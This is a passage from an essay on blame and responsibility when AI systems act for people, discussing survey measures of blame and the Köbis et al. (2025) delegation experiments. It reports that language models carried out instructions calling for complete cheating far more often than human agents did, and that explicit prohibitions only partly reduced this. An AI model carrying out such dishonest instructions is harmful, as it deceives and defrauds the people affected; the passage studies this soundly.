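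"Blame" may also mean different things to different participants. Someone who rates an AI system's blame at six out of ten might mean that it caused the poisoning, that its behaviour showed something bad about it, or that it would be fair to resent it. These meanings correspond roughly to causation, attributability and accountability, and a person could sensibly rate each differently. So a high score doesn't show that the public thinks machines can deserve punishment.

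Experiments on delegation avoid some of these problems because they measure what people do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could have a machine do it by setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% chose full honesty. Most people who had to give the machine explicit rules were honest.

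Participants in the goal-setting version could ask the machine for more profit without telling it to lie and leave the method to it, as the shop's manager did when he asked for an empty queue. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for a language model or for another person. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out instructions that called for complete cheating. Rules that explicitly forbade cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

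These results give courts good reason to be suspicious when someone says they only set the goal. People may choose vague instructions because vagueness makes dishonesty more comfortable, and excusing them for it would encourage more of it. But the experiments don't show that someone who asks for profit is as guilty as someone who asks for lies. That depends on whether the person knew, or should have known, how the AI would make the profit, and on whether vagueness makes a wrong less serious or only less unpleasant to commit.

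For a similar reason, surveys of blame don't settle the moral question. Most people might resent a system that can't understand resentment, or forgive a manager because they don't know he had read a warning. A company could use their reactions to predict what will probably anger its customers, and a lawyer could use them to predict what a jury might think. If the jurors learned about the warning, many would presumably change their minds about the manager, even though the system hadn't changed.
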